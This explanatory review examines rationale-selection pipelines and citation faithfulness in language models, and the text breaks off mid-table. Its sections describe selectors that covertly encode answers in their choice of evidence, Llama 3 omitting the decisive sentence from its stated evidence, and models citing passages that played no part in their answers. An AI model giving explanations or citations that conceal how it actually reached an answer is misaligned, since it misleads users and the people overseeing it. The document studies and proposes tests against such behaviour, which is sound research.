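Zheng and colleagues want a selector that people can understand, which first collects the relevant evidence for every possible answer and then leaves the decision to the reader. If people could confirm that a selector works this way, the pipeline would meet their expectations, and they would catch a selector that was really a black box. But Zheng and colleagues don't build such a selector, and they note that there is no standard method for interpreting the networks used as selectors.

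One understandable selector would be a fixed rule, such as choosing the sentences that share the most words with the question. Anyone could repeat the selection by hand, and the rule cannot work out the answer. But it would miss a lot of evidence, such as the biography that contains the answer to the question about Joe Buck's father.

The better order depends on what the rationale is for. Predict-select-verify suits someone who wants the most accurate answer and a passage to check it against. It is little help to someone who needs to know that a particular paragraph played no part in a decision, because the model that answered had read that paragraph. An answer-from-rationale pipeline could show that the paragraph played no part, but only if the selector hadn't used it to settle the answer.

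### Do separate training and blind markup solve the problem?

Training the extractor separately from the final classifier, as FRESH does, removes the incentive to encode the answer in its choices, because the extractor gets no feedback from the classifier. But those choices can still reflect what the support model predicted from the full text, and the final classifier can learn to use any resulting pattern. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test, FRESH's masks were less predictive of the decisions than the masks from Lei and colleagues' system on four of the five tasks with results for both. FRESH's masks still predicted the decisions better than chance on all six of its tasks.

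Training the selector on human-marked evidence doesn't remove the problem either. People usually mark the text that supports the verdict they have reached, so the selector can better predict which phrases they marked in a mixed review if it works out the verdict first. Jacovi and Goldberg's Iran example assumes a selector trained on human-marked evidence. Few people would give "Iran" as their reason for disliking a film, so the selector learns to pick "disappointed" instead.

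The honest student's markup step doesn't see the question, so the student can't use the brackets to insert the answer. But its selection step sees both the question and the whole marked-up passage, so it can work out the answer before it selects anything. Its training may encourage this. The student learned to select from PaLM's choices, and PaLM's prompts contained solved examples. Eisenstein and colleagues started from the correct answer when they made those examples. They searched each passage for sentences containing the answer and took the one most similar to the question.

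This matters less when the rationale states the answer. Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether each rationale logically supported the student's answer, and it judged that the rationale did for 81% of SQuAD questions and 64% of QuoRef questions. In those cases a person can check the answer against the rationale, however the selector arrived at it. But they can't tell from the rationale whether the selector left out another sentence that supported a different answer.

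## How can hidden signals in selected evidence be detected and prevented?

A user can't tell from one rationale why the selector chose it, but someone who can run the selector on many texts can measure how much its choices reveal about the label. In the earlier invented example, 60% of all reviews containing "disappointed" were negative, but among reviews where the selector chose that word, 95% were. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) bases its formal definition of encoding on this kind of gap.

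### When a selection says more than its words

Let *y* be the answer, *v* the positions that the selector chose, and *a* the words at those positions. *E*_v is 1 if the selector chose exactly those positions and 0 if it chose anything else. The selector is encoding if, for some selections that really occur,

*p*(*y* | words at *v* are *a*, and *E*_v = 1) ≠ *p*(*y* | words at *v* are *a*)

The right-hand side covers all texts with those words in those places, while the left-hand side covers only the texts from which the selector passed those words on. If the two sides differ, knowing that the selector chose those words helps predict the answer even when the words themselves are already known. The answer can be the correct one from a dataset or the one a model gave, but the model's answer is the one that matters for explaining the model.

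*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two numbers are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is their sum, so getting it reliably should require seeing both.

| Probability | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Answer | Selector passes on | Chance of this answer, from the value alone | Chance of this answer, given the selection too |
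|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 2 | *x*₁ = 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | *x*₂ = 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 | *x*₂ = 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0.25 | 1 |

If all you know is that *x*₁ is 1, the sum could equally well be 1 or 2. But this selector passes *x*₁ to the reader only when both numbers are 1, so a reader that has learned this will correctly answer 2 every time.

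Puli and colleagues say a selector that doesn't encode has a "what you see is what you get" property. The two probabilities in the definition are equal, so someone who judges the rationale only by its content reaches the same conclusion as someone who knows how the selector works. A fixed rule, such as always selecting the first sentence, has this property.

A selector can encode a hidden signal in its choice of real evidence, without using odd punctuation or irrelevant words. Puli and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain who have a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray does. A selector that passes on only the more useful image leaves out the blood test, but its choice of image reveals the result.

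Like the selection patterns in the previous section, encoding doesn't prove that the selector chose the answer before selecting the evidence. A selector that includes every opinion in a review also meets the definition of encoding, because a rationale containing only "disappointed" shows that the review had no praise.

### Which scores detect encoding?

Several popular scores for rationales fail to detect encoding. ROAR masks the selected words, trains a new model on what remains, and gives the rationale a good score if the new model does badly. Puli and colleagues test it on three random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. The answer matches *a* 90% of the time when *c* is 1, and matches *b* 90% of the time when *c* is 0. A selector that uses *c* to choose between *a* and *b*, then passes on only the chosen bit, is encoding because it hides the bit that determined its choice. ROAR still gives this selector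 the best possible score, because the two remaining bits don't help predict the answer. A variant that deletes the words instead of masking them, which Puli and colleagues call FRESH after Jain and colleagues' pipeline, fails in the same way.

EVAL-X trains a separate model on randomly chosen parts of each input, then measures the log-probability this model gives the correct answer when it sees only the selected part. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) explains why the parts are random. A model retrained on one method's selections can learn how that method encodes the answer and so give it a high score. The selector with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes the answer, but if the rationale has to be short, a selector that does can still outscore one that doesn't. With only one bit allowed in the example above, the encoding selector scores about −0.44 and always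 passing on *a* scores about −0.61, where zero is a perfect score.

Puli and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information the selection adds about the answer, given the words)

The term in brackets is a mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the selector doesn't encode. If α is large enough, every encoding selector scores below every non-encoding one. For a balanced yes-or-no question, the threshold between the two groups is −0.69, the score for always giving each answer a probability of 50%.

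They compared the scores on images with a colour on the left and two animals on the right, one above the other. The colour determines which animal gives the answer, "dog" or "not dog". Higher scores are better in all three columns:

| What the selector passes on | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal it points to | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
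| The top or bottom colour patch, depending on the answer | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best matches the answer | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The animal the colour points to, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks both honest selectors above all three encoding ones. REAL-X, an earlier method intended to prevent encoding, learned the strategy in the last row for every image.

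Puli and colleagues then tested Llama 3, a language model not trained as a selector. They generated 10,000 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and the words that explained it. For the example above, it listed only "hollow" when the review ended with "That is it" and only "resplendent" when it ended with the reversal. In over 70% of reviews, it named the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

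To see why this is encoding, suppose that half the reviews have the reversal and the adjectives are good or bad at random. If the film's original adjective is "hollow", the verdict is always negative without the reversal and negative half the time with it, which makes it negative 75% of the time overall. But once you know that Llama 3 selected "hollow", a negative verdict is almost certain.

On the five most common selections, the STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the dividing line. The information term was 0.114, about a sixth of the maximum for a yes-or-no answer, and the researchers multiplied it by 20. The prompt also gave conflicting instructions, asking the model for as few words as possible but also for all the words it had looked at. The experiment shows that a prompted model can encode without being trained to, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary documents.

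### Leaking the answer and leaking the text

Oosterhuis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leak. In label leakage, knowing that the selector made this selection changes the probability of the answer. This is almost the same as Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding. In feature leakage, the selection changes the probabilities of the unselected text. The selector in the two-number example has both leaks. When it passes on *x*₁ = 1, it also reveals that *x*₂ is 1.

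Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that feature leakage implies label leakage when the text is correlated with the answer, but a selection can also reveal something irrelevant to the answer. Suppose every job application mentions both a team and a budget, and a selector passes on the team for women and the budget for men. If gender has no bearing on the correct answer, there may be no label leakage, but the reader could still infer the applicant's gender, which the pipeline was supposed to hide. Checking for feature leakage therefore tests whether unselected text stays out of the decision, which the definition of encoding doesn't fully cover.

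They prove that a selector has neither kind of leak exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the selected content. Two texts are enough to show a leak if they have the same words in the selected places but the selector is more likely to choose those words from one than from the other, because something outside the selection must have affected the choice. Zheng and colleagues produced such a pair whenever replacing an unselected word with a synonym changed the selection.

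Preventing all leaks restricts how a selector can choose evidence. Oosterhuis and colleagues' method, SUWR, starts with none of the input revealed, so its first choice can't depend on the input. At each step it either stops or reveals another part, based only on what it has already revealed. Everything it reveals stays in the rationale. On the Eshmun passage, a selector working this way could open a fixed sentence first, use it to decide which to open next, and pass on every sentence it opened. It could not read the whole passage and pass on only the best sentence, which is what makes most selectors useful.

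Oosterhuis and colleagues tested whether existing methods leak by constructing a problem with ten yes-or-no inputs and computing the best accuracy possible without leakage for each amount of selected input. All four methods they tested, including REAL-X, exceeded this limit. TabNet, one of the four, predicted perfectly from two inputs, although the answer depends on all ten. On another set of problems, SUWR predicted new cases better than the leaking methods did. The researchers suggest that leaks make it easier to learn patterns that hold only in the training data.

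Jethani and colleagues use "label leakage" in another sense, for explanation methods that are told which answer to explain. In their example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain". An explanation for readmission that leaves out "denies" could make a 55% risk look like 80%. The same problem can arise in Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify, because its selector looks for text to support an answer it has already been given.

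### How joint training gets stuck on poor evidence

Nothing in the training objective has to ask for a code, or even favour poor evidence, for the selector to end up choosing it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a trap they call interlocking. In their toy example, a text has two sentences, the first more informative than the second. The numbers are prediction errors:

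| | Reader has adapted to sentence 1 | Reader has adapted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector passes on sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector passes on sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is an error of 1. But suppose the selector starts with sentence 2 and the reader learns to use it. Switching the selector to sentence 1 would raise the error from 2 to 10, because the reader hasn't been trained on that sentence. Retraining the reader on sentence 1 wouldn't help either while the selector still passes on sentence 2. Neither stage can lower the error by changing alone, so training stays at an error of 2.

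With a fixed reader, the average error follows a straight line as the selector's probability of choosing sentence 1 goes from 0 to 1. With the best reader for each probability, the error is the lowest of many such lines at that point, which forms a concave curve, like a hill. Its low points are at the two ends, and training can move toward the wrong one.

Yu and colleagues caused this deliberately by first training the reader on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then training both stages to rate another aspect. After 20 rounds of this initial training, Lei and colleagues' design selected the opening sentence in 80.5% of reviews when rating aroma and 100% when rating palate. It still got about three quarters of the verdicts right, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

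The paper's remedy, A2R, adds a second reader during training. This reader receives every sentence, weighted by the selector's preferences, so the selector can learn that a neglected sentence is useful. Training also penalizes differences between the two readers' predictions. After training, the first reader alone produces the final answer, still using only the selected text. With A2R, the opening sentence's share of selections fell from 80.5% to 41.5% for aroma but stayed at 97% for palate. On ordinary beer reviews, without the head start, the overlap between selected and human-marked words (measured by F1) rose from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate.

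### How a selector creates a correlation

Interlocking can leave the selector with weak evidence. In the full-stop code that Liu and colleagues describe, the selected text was no evidence at all in the original data. An invented dataset of 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, all of which contain both a full stop and a comma, shows how such a code can grow:

1. In the full reviews, a full stop says nothing about the verdict, because every review has one.
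2. Early in training, the selector happens to pass on a full stop from 275 positive and 225 negative reviews, and a comma from the rest. Of the rationales with a full stop, 55% now come from positive reviews.
3. The reader picks up this pattern, and the selector adapts to the reader. If the split reaches 400 to 100, a full stop indicates a positive review 80% of the time, and the loop continues.

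This correlation can arise even if the dataset has no misleading correlations, so removing them beforehand would not prevent it. In Liu and colleagues' notation, *P*(*Y* | *T*) = *P*(*Y*) holds for a pattern *T* before selection by *g*, but the two probabilities can differ afterward. This is encoding as Puli and colleagues define it, using a word whose ordinary meaning contributes nothing.

Liu and colleagues detect the pattern with an attacker, a second selector trained to choose text that makes the reader give the wrong answer. If the reader treats full stops as positive, the attacker can select one from a negative review, and the reader will label the review positive. To correct this, they train the reader to give each answer a probability of 50% when it sees the attacker's selections, while continuing its normal training on the main selector's choices. The two steps alternate, so the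 attacker is repeatedly trained to find patterns the reader still uses.

An attacker looking for positive evidence in a negative review may find a real phrase such as "great smell", which the reader shouldn't learn to ignore. Liu and colleagues show that the reader should still assign "positive" a probability of at least 75% when it sees such a phrase, provided the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. If it is equally common in both, half of the training examples push the probability towards 100% and half towards 50%, which averages to 75%.

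On all three beer-review tasks, the attacker succeeded often without the correction but only around 50% of the time with it, about what random answers would give. Adding the method to Lei and colleagues' design improved the overlap with human-marked words in all nine beer-review settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 F1 points. When the selector kept about 10% of a review to judge appearance, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 and verdict accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.8%. Each text result comes from a single random starting point, but luck is unlikely to explain gains in all nine settings.

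The attack results are more direct evidence about the reader than the better overlap with human choices, which shows that the rationales are more plausible. A successful attack doesn't prove that the reader learned a meaningless code, because real praise in a mixed review could also flip the verdict. Someone has to look at what the attacker selected to tell the two apart. The correction also doesn't stop a selector from choosing the answer first and passing on only the real evidence that supports it.

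### Checking what the selector left behind

If a selector signals the answer by passing on only a full stop, the real evidence remains in the unselected text. To prevent such codes, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses complement control, which trains an opponent to predict the answer from everything the selector left out. The selector gets a better training score when the reader succeeds and the opponent fails, so training favors including the real evidence.

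The study tested this on passages about a beer's appearance, with and without telling the selector what a full-text classifier had predicted. For the versions trained without an opponent, the researchers trained one afterwards to measure what was left. Accuracies are in percent:

| Selector | Reader | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the prediction | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Not told the prediction, trained against an opponent | 82.9 | 73.2 |
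| Told the prediction | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Told the prediction, trained against an opponent | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The reader is most accurate with the third selector, but the opponent does almost as well without the rationale. Complement control removed much of the evidence left outside the rationales and lowered the reader's accuracy by 1.7 points. For the "swamp water" beer, it replaced the uninformative rationale with "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". The opponent was still right over 73% of the time, so much evidence remained outside the rationales.

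Zheng and colleagues reply that a code can survive complement control. Their black-box selector signals its verdict by passing on either the first word or the first two words. It could also pass on all the real evidence, which would leave nothing useful for the opponent in the remaining text and make the rationale look more reasonable. The reader could still ignore the evidence and use only the signal. Like ROAR, complement control would miss this because it examines what the selector left out, not how the reader uses what it received.

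This shows that complement control can't rule out a code, but it doesn't show that training with complement control will produce one. Once the rationale contains the real evidence, the reader can get the answer from the words, so a code helps less. The method is still useful against rationales that contain only a full stop.

### Testing a prompted language model

When a pipeline consists of two prompts to existing language models, nobody trains the selector and reader together, so they can't develop a code through the feedback loops described above. A2R, complement control and Liu and colleagues' correction all change the models' parameters, which users of a commercial model usually can't do. They can still run some of the underlying checks with ordinary prompts, such as asking the reader to answer from the unselected text, or searching the document for an extract that changes the reader's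 answer.

Measuring encoding with STRIPE-X doesn't require access to the tested model's parameters either. Puli and colleagues only prompted Llama 3, but they had to train two smaller models on its selections, using about 6,100 reviews. The whole procedure took less than two hours on one graphics processor. The method worked because the reviews followed a template and the same selections recurred often. In ordinary documents, almost every selection would be different, so there would be few comparable cases for estimating the probabilities.

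Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition leads to a simpler test, in which a tester keeps the selected words, changes something else, and runs the selector again. Llama 3's reviews provide such a pair. Both versions contain "resplendent" and "hollow" in the same places, but changing the unselected final sentence moved the selection from one word to the other. Since a model's output can vary between runs, a tester should run the selector several times on each version and compare how often each selection appears. A clear difference shows a leak, but failing to find one in a few pairs doesn't rule out a leak.

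The reader may still not use the information that the selection reveals. An untrained reader has not learned the selector's patterns, but a prompt that introduces "hollow" as the key evidence may lead it to assume that the word describes the film. A tester could give the reader the same words twice, described once as the key evidence and once as randomly picked. If the answer or the reader's confidence changes, the reader is relying on the claim of selection as well as on the words.

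## Does the reader use the evidence or what it already remembers?

The reader in a pipeline receives only the selected evidence, but it can also answer from what it learned in training. Suppose the question is "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and the selector passes on a sentence that describes the gates as large and golden but doesn't mention Saint Peter. A reader that learned about the tradition in training can still correctly answer "Saint Peter", even though the sentence doesn't supply that answer. An end-to-end model would probably give the same answer, so comparing the two systems wouldn't reveal that the reader's answer came from memory.

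### Changing the names

The main test gives the reader a passage that contradicts what it remembers. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place. They replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a different answer and changed the reference answer to match. In the altered passage for "Who did US fight in world war 1?", the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. A reader that uses the passage should answer "Taiwan", but the model in their example still answered "Germany".

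They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated:

memorization ratio = *p*_o / (*p*_o + *p*_s)

Here *p*_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and *p*_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. For one reader, the ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had also appeared in its training set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. On questions with answers seen in training, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

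The ratio leaves out every answer that is neither the original nor the substitute, and there were many of these. When a passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". A low ratio therefore doesn't mean the reader used the text well. Some of these errors are also due to the altered passages, since people found the intended answer in 82% of them, compared with 91% of the originals.

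Training makes a large difference. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training set, the 27.1% fell to 1.9%. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a reader trained with many passages per question had ratios below 3.6% on one dataset and 8.5% on another. The honest student's training should help similarly, because it uses only rationales from which PaLM reached roughly the right answer.

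Eisenstein and colleagues ran the name test on SQuAD, replacing Winston Churchill with Patti Smith and AT&T with the New York Knicks. All their models scored 3 to 4 F1 points lower, with comparable exact match, and the researchers concluded that the models relied mainly on the passage. This seems right, because answering "Winston Churchill" scores zero when the reference answer is "Patti Smith", so heavy use of memory would have lowered the scores far more. Some of the drop may also come from the swaps, which sometimes broke the grammar. But the end-to-end model did about as well as the pipeline, so the result is not evidence that the pipeline's design reduces the use of memory.

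The test also mostly covers cases where the text contains an answer. If the honest student fills a gap in its rationale with a made-up detail that happens to be right, the answer counts as correct, and the accuracy score doesn't show that the detail came from memory or a guess.

### What current models do when text and memory conflict

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five large models on 450 factual questions, each with a one-sentence "document" giving a wrong answer. The figures are percentages, and the last column covers 100 of the questions:

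| Model | Right with no document | Follows the sentence | Follows it after first giving its own answer | Follows it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

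The second column of figures is the closest to a pipeline, whose reader also gets a question and a short text. Four of the five models almost always followed the sentence. Llama followed it less often when the subject was famous, 72.0% of the time for the most-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 94.7% for the least-viewed. Some of the sentences were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed it every time, so a prompted pipeline should include that instruction.

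The instruction doesn't always work, though. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer only from a passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than when the passage agreed with them. One such passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. The questions were multiple-choice and could require some inference, and the model had to write an explanation before choosing. Conflict had little effect when models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. Memory may therefore influence a reader that infers its answer from a rationale more than one that copies a name.

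If the reader's answer follows a false sentence, this shows that text can override memory. It doesn't show whether the reader used the text or its memory when given the original rationale, because both may lead to the same answer.

### No text, irrelevant text and wrong text

Some extra runs of the reader help to separate the two. This is what they would show for the heaven question, using one of Longpre and colleagues' substitutions, the fashion designer Mary Quant:

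| What the reader receives with the question | A reader that uses only the text | A reader that uses only memory |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence naming Saint Peter | "Saint Peter" | "Saint Peter" |
| No text | Declines | "Saint Peter" |
| A sentence about golden gates | Declines | "Saint Peter" |
| The first sentence with Mary Quant's name instead | "Mary Quant" | "Saint Peter" |

The name test is hard to interpret without the no-text run. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low memorization ratio may only mean the model never knew the original answer. GPT-5.5 got 38% of Jeripity Venkata's questions wrong without a document, so for many of those questions it had no correct memory to override.

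But a reader that can answer from memory may not do so once the prompt contains text. Jeripity Venkata cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which models did not use their stored knowledge in over 60% of cases when given a passage, even an irrelevant one. The no-text run can therefore overstate how much memory contributes when the reader has a rationale. An irrelevant sentence is a better control because the prompt still contains text. Longpre and colleagues describe a study by Krishna and colleagues in which a system wrote long answers about equally well with random documents as with retrieved ones, which strongly suggests that the retrieved documents contributed little.

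Giving the reader a wrong rationale can also show whether it uses the text. If its answer changes to "Mary Quant", the text must have affected it, whereas a reader that declines to answer without text could just be cautious.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) combined these conditions for three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models were prompted to decline if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, the models answered at most 1% of questions. When one passage contained a false name, such as Anne Archer in place of the singer Tami Lynn, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false name and only 3% were right. With no text, the models got 12% of these questions right.

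Setiawan counts every answer to an altered passage as a failure, because a useful system should detect misinformation. But repeating the false name is the faithful response for a pipeline that is supposed to answer from its rationale. A reader can't identify "Anne Archer" as wrong without knowledge from outside the rationale, unless the altered text is inconsistent in some other way.

One of Setiawan's checks uses what the model already remembers. The model also answers the question without any text, and the system declines to answer if the model is fairly confident in that answer and it conflicts with the first. This cut answers to questions with altered passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also cut answers to questions with good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. Because the model's memory can now block an answer, the rationale no longer determines the system's output by itself. A pipeline with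 this check might be safer to use, but its explanations would have to report when memory blocked an answer.

### Readers that can decline

A less drastic option is to let the reader decline when evidence is missing. *Towards Interpretable and Reliable Reading Comprehension* (Nishida et al., 2021) presents a pipeline whose reader can answer "Can Not Answer". The selector first gives the reader every sentence that scores above a threshold. If the reader declines, the selector adds the next-best sentence and the reader tries again, until it answers or the rationale reaches five sentences.

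During training, "Can Not Answer" became the correct answer whenever the selected sentences missed any of the marked evidence. This discourages the reader from guessing based on partial evidence. The pipeline also selected useful sentences that the annotators hadn't marked. For a question asking for the sequel to a 1992 video game, it selected the sentence identifying *Fade to Black* as the sequel to *Flashback*.

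The researchers compared the pipeline with an end-to-end model that could also decline. Of their 7,385 test questions, 5,296 came with at least one necessary sentence missing:

| | Pipeline | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Declined when one necessary sentence was missing | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Declined when nothing was missing | 25.3% | 13.3% |
| Exact match, counting correct refusals | 80.2% | 75.7% |

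The last row overstates how well the pipeline answered questions. Declining every question would have scored 71.7%. The refusal rates imply that the pipeline answered about 44% of the answerable questions correctly and the end-to-end model about 51%. The pipeline scored higher only because it declined more often. That may be preferable in medicine, where an unsupported answer can do more harm than no answer.

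*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) checks the evidence after a system has proposed an answer. A verifier estimates whether each passage supports the answer, contradicts it or does neither. A small classifier then combines these estimates, because a question may need facts from several passages. The system gives the answer only if the passages together support it.

When this system answered only the 30% of cases it rated safest, 16.4% of its answers lacked adequate support, compared with 25.9% for a version that simply averaged the passages' scores. At 70% there was no improvement. The classifier also did much better than GPT-4o on the test questions, which the researchers had built by removing or altering evidence. But GPT-4o did much better at detecting unsupported answers in HaluBench, a set of more natural examples, with an F1 of 0.74 compared with 0.33. ("F1" here combines how many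 of the unsupported answers a system catches with how many of its warnings are right.)

A check like this could reject "Saint Peter" when the only evidence is a sentence about golden gates. But like other checks of correctness, it can't show whether a supported answer came from the evidence.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, train the reader to answer or decline depending on the evidence. They borrow the idea from Merlin-Arthur protocols in complexity theory, in which Merlin offers a proof and Arthur checks it. Here Arthur is the reader, a language model. Merlin hides parts of the text to make the right answer more likely, and an adversary, Morgana, hides parts to make a wrong answer more likely. Arthur isn't told which of them prepared the text.

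To choose what to hide, the method masks one sentence (or word) at a time and measures how Arthur's probabilities change. Merlin and Morgana then each hide the 60% of the text that best serves their purpose. Arthur trains on the original and both masked versions. It should give the right answer for the original and Merlin's version, and either the right answer or "Reject" for Morgana's.

Let ε_c be the rate at which Arthur fails to answer correctly from Merlin's text, and ε_s the rate at which Morgana gets a wrong answer. The theory gives a lower bound on precision, which measures how reliably the selected text indicates the right answer:

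precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s)

If both error rates are 10%, precision is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1/1 = 0.8. The next step converts this into information. Let *H*(*p*) be the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*. Then:

Explained Information Fraction = (1 − *H*(precision)) / (1 − *H*(accuracy))

The numerator is the information about the right answer that the selected text is guaranteed to carry, and the denominator is an estimate of the information in Arthur's ordinary answers. With a precision of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%, the fraction is 0.28/0.53, or about 0.52. The published results use a conditional version, which covers only questions that Arthur gets right from the original text and sets the denominator to 1.

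These are the results for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, after standard fine-tuning and after Merlin-Arthur training. Completeness is the success rate with Merlin's text, and soundness is the share of Morgana's texts that don't produce a wrong answer:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Completeness (%) | Soundness (%) | Explained Information Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Standard | 74 | 99 | 84 | 0.34 |
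| SQuAD 2.0 | Merlin-Arthur | 72 | 99 | 96 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | Standard | 80 | 98 | 26 | 0 |
| HotpotQA | Merlin-Arthur | 83 | 90 | 90 | 0.31 |
| TriviaQA | Standard | 59 | 99 | 91 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | Merlin-Arthur | 57 | 99 | 91 | 0.29 |

The biggest gain in soundness was on HotpotQA, which has no unanswerable questions from which a model could learn to decline. For the two larger models, the fraction after Merlin-Arthur training ranged from 0.35 to 0.61. Soundness didn't always improve; for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, it was 92% after standard training and 85% after Merlin-Arthur training.

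The published fractions warrant some caution because they don't all match the formula. The two TriviaQA rows have the same completeness and soundness, so the formula gives about 0.55 for both, but the published fractions are 0.03 and 0.29. The calculation must have used something other than these averages.

The guarantee also assumes that Morgana is at least as good at finding misleading selections as Merlin is at finding helpful ones, although both use an approximate search. Useful features must be spread fairly evenly between right and wrong answers, and these two classes must be balanced, with all wrong answers counted as one class.

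Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantee is about how much the selected text reveals about the right answer. It doesn't show that Arthur got the answer from that text. If Morgana hides all the evidence and Arthur answers correctly from memory, the response counts as sound and training doesn't penalize it.

A simpler test on SQuAD 2.0 gives better evidence about memory. Before training, the probability of the right answer rose again when Morgana's mask covered nearly all the text, which Deiseroth and colleagues attribute to the models answering from memory. This rise disappeared after training. But Morgana only hides text and never inserts a false name, so Arthur doesn't learn to question a passage about war with Taiwan. The researchers acknowledge that the model will treat misinformation in a document as proof.

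## When an ordinary language model cites a source, how often did it use that source?

Most systems that cite sources use one language model instead of a separate selector and reader. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model reads all the passages that a search tool found, writes an answer and marks its statements with passage numbers.

Researchers test whether a statement came from the passage it cites by changing the passages and checking whether the answer or the citation changes. In small open models, up to about 16% of the claims researchers could check came from memory and contradicted the passages, yet most of those claims still had a citation. It remains unclear how often the other claims came from the passages they cited.

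### Moving a citation with a few copied words

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that irrelevant text shouldn't change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. Their planting test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The tester copies a few words that had a citation into a passage the model didn't cite for them.
3. The model answers again, and the tester checks whether it now cites the altered passage for those words.

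The copied text was usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin" from an answer about the world's biggest penguin. Those words alone don't support a claim about size. If the model switches its citation to a passage because those words were added to it, the model seems to be matching words.

The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for this kind of work, on real search questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of reruns in which the copied statement reappeared.

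The setup may have made citations unusually easy to shift from one passage to another. Following Cohere's procedure, Command R+ first predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them. It therefore has an answer before it attaches any citations, unlike a model that writes both together.

### The control that was missing

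In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from an article about the actor. Passage 4 was the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

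They also asked how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the planted words:

attributable rate = *P*(cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the words go into a retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite. Removing them restores the original prompt exactly. Because the model always picks its most likely next token, it then gives its original answer, which doesn't cite that passage, so the control rate is zero by design.

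The control matters much more when the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. Suppose the tester counts a citation to that passage anywhere in the new answer. These are the results for Qwen, in percent:

| Dataset | Uncited passage, words planted | Uncited passage, no words | Already cited passage, words planted | Already cited passage, no words |
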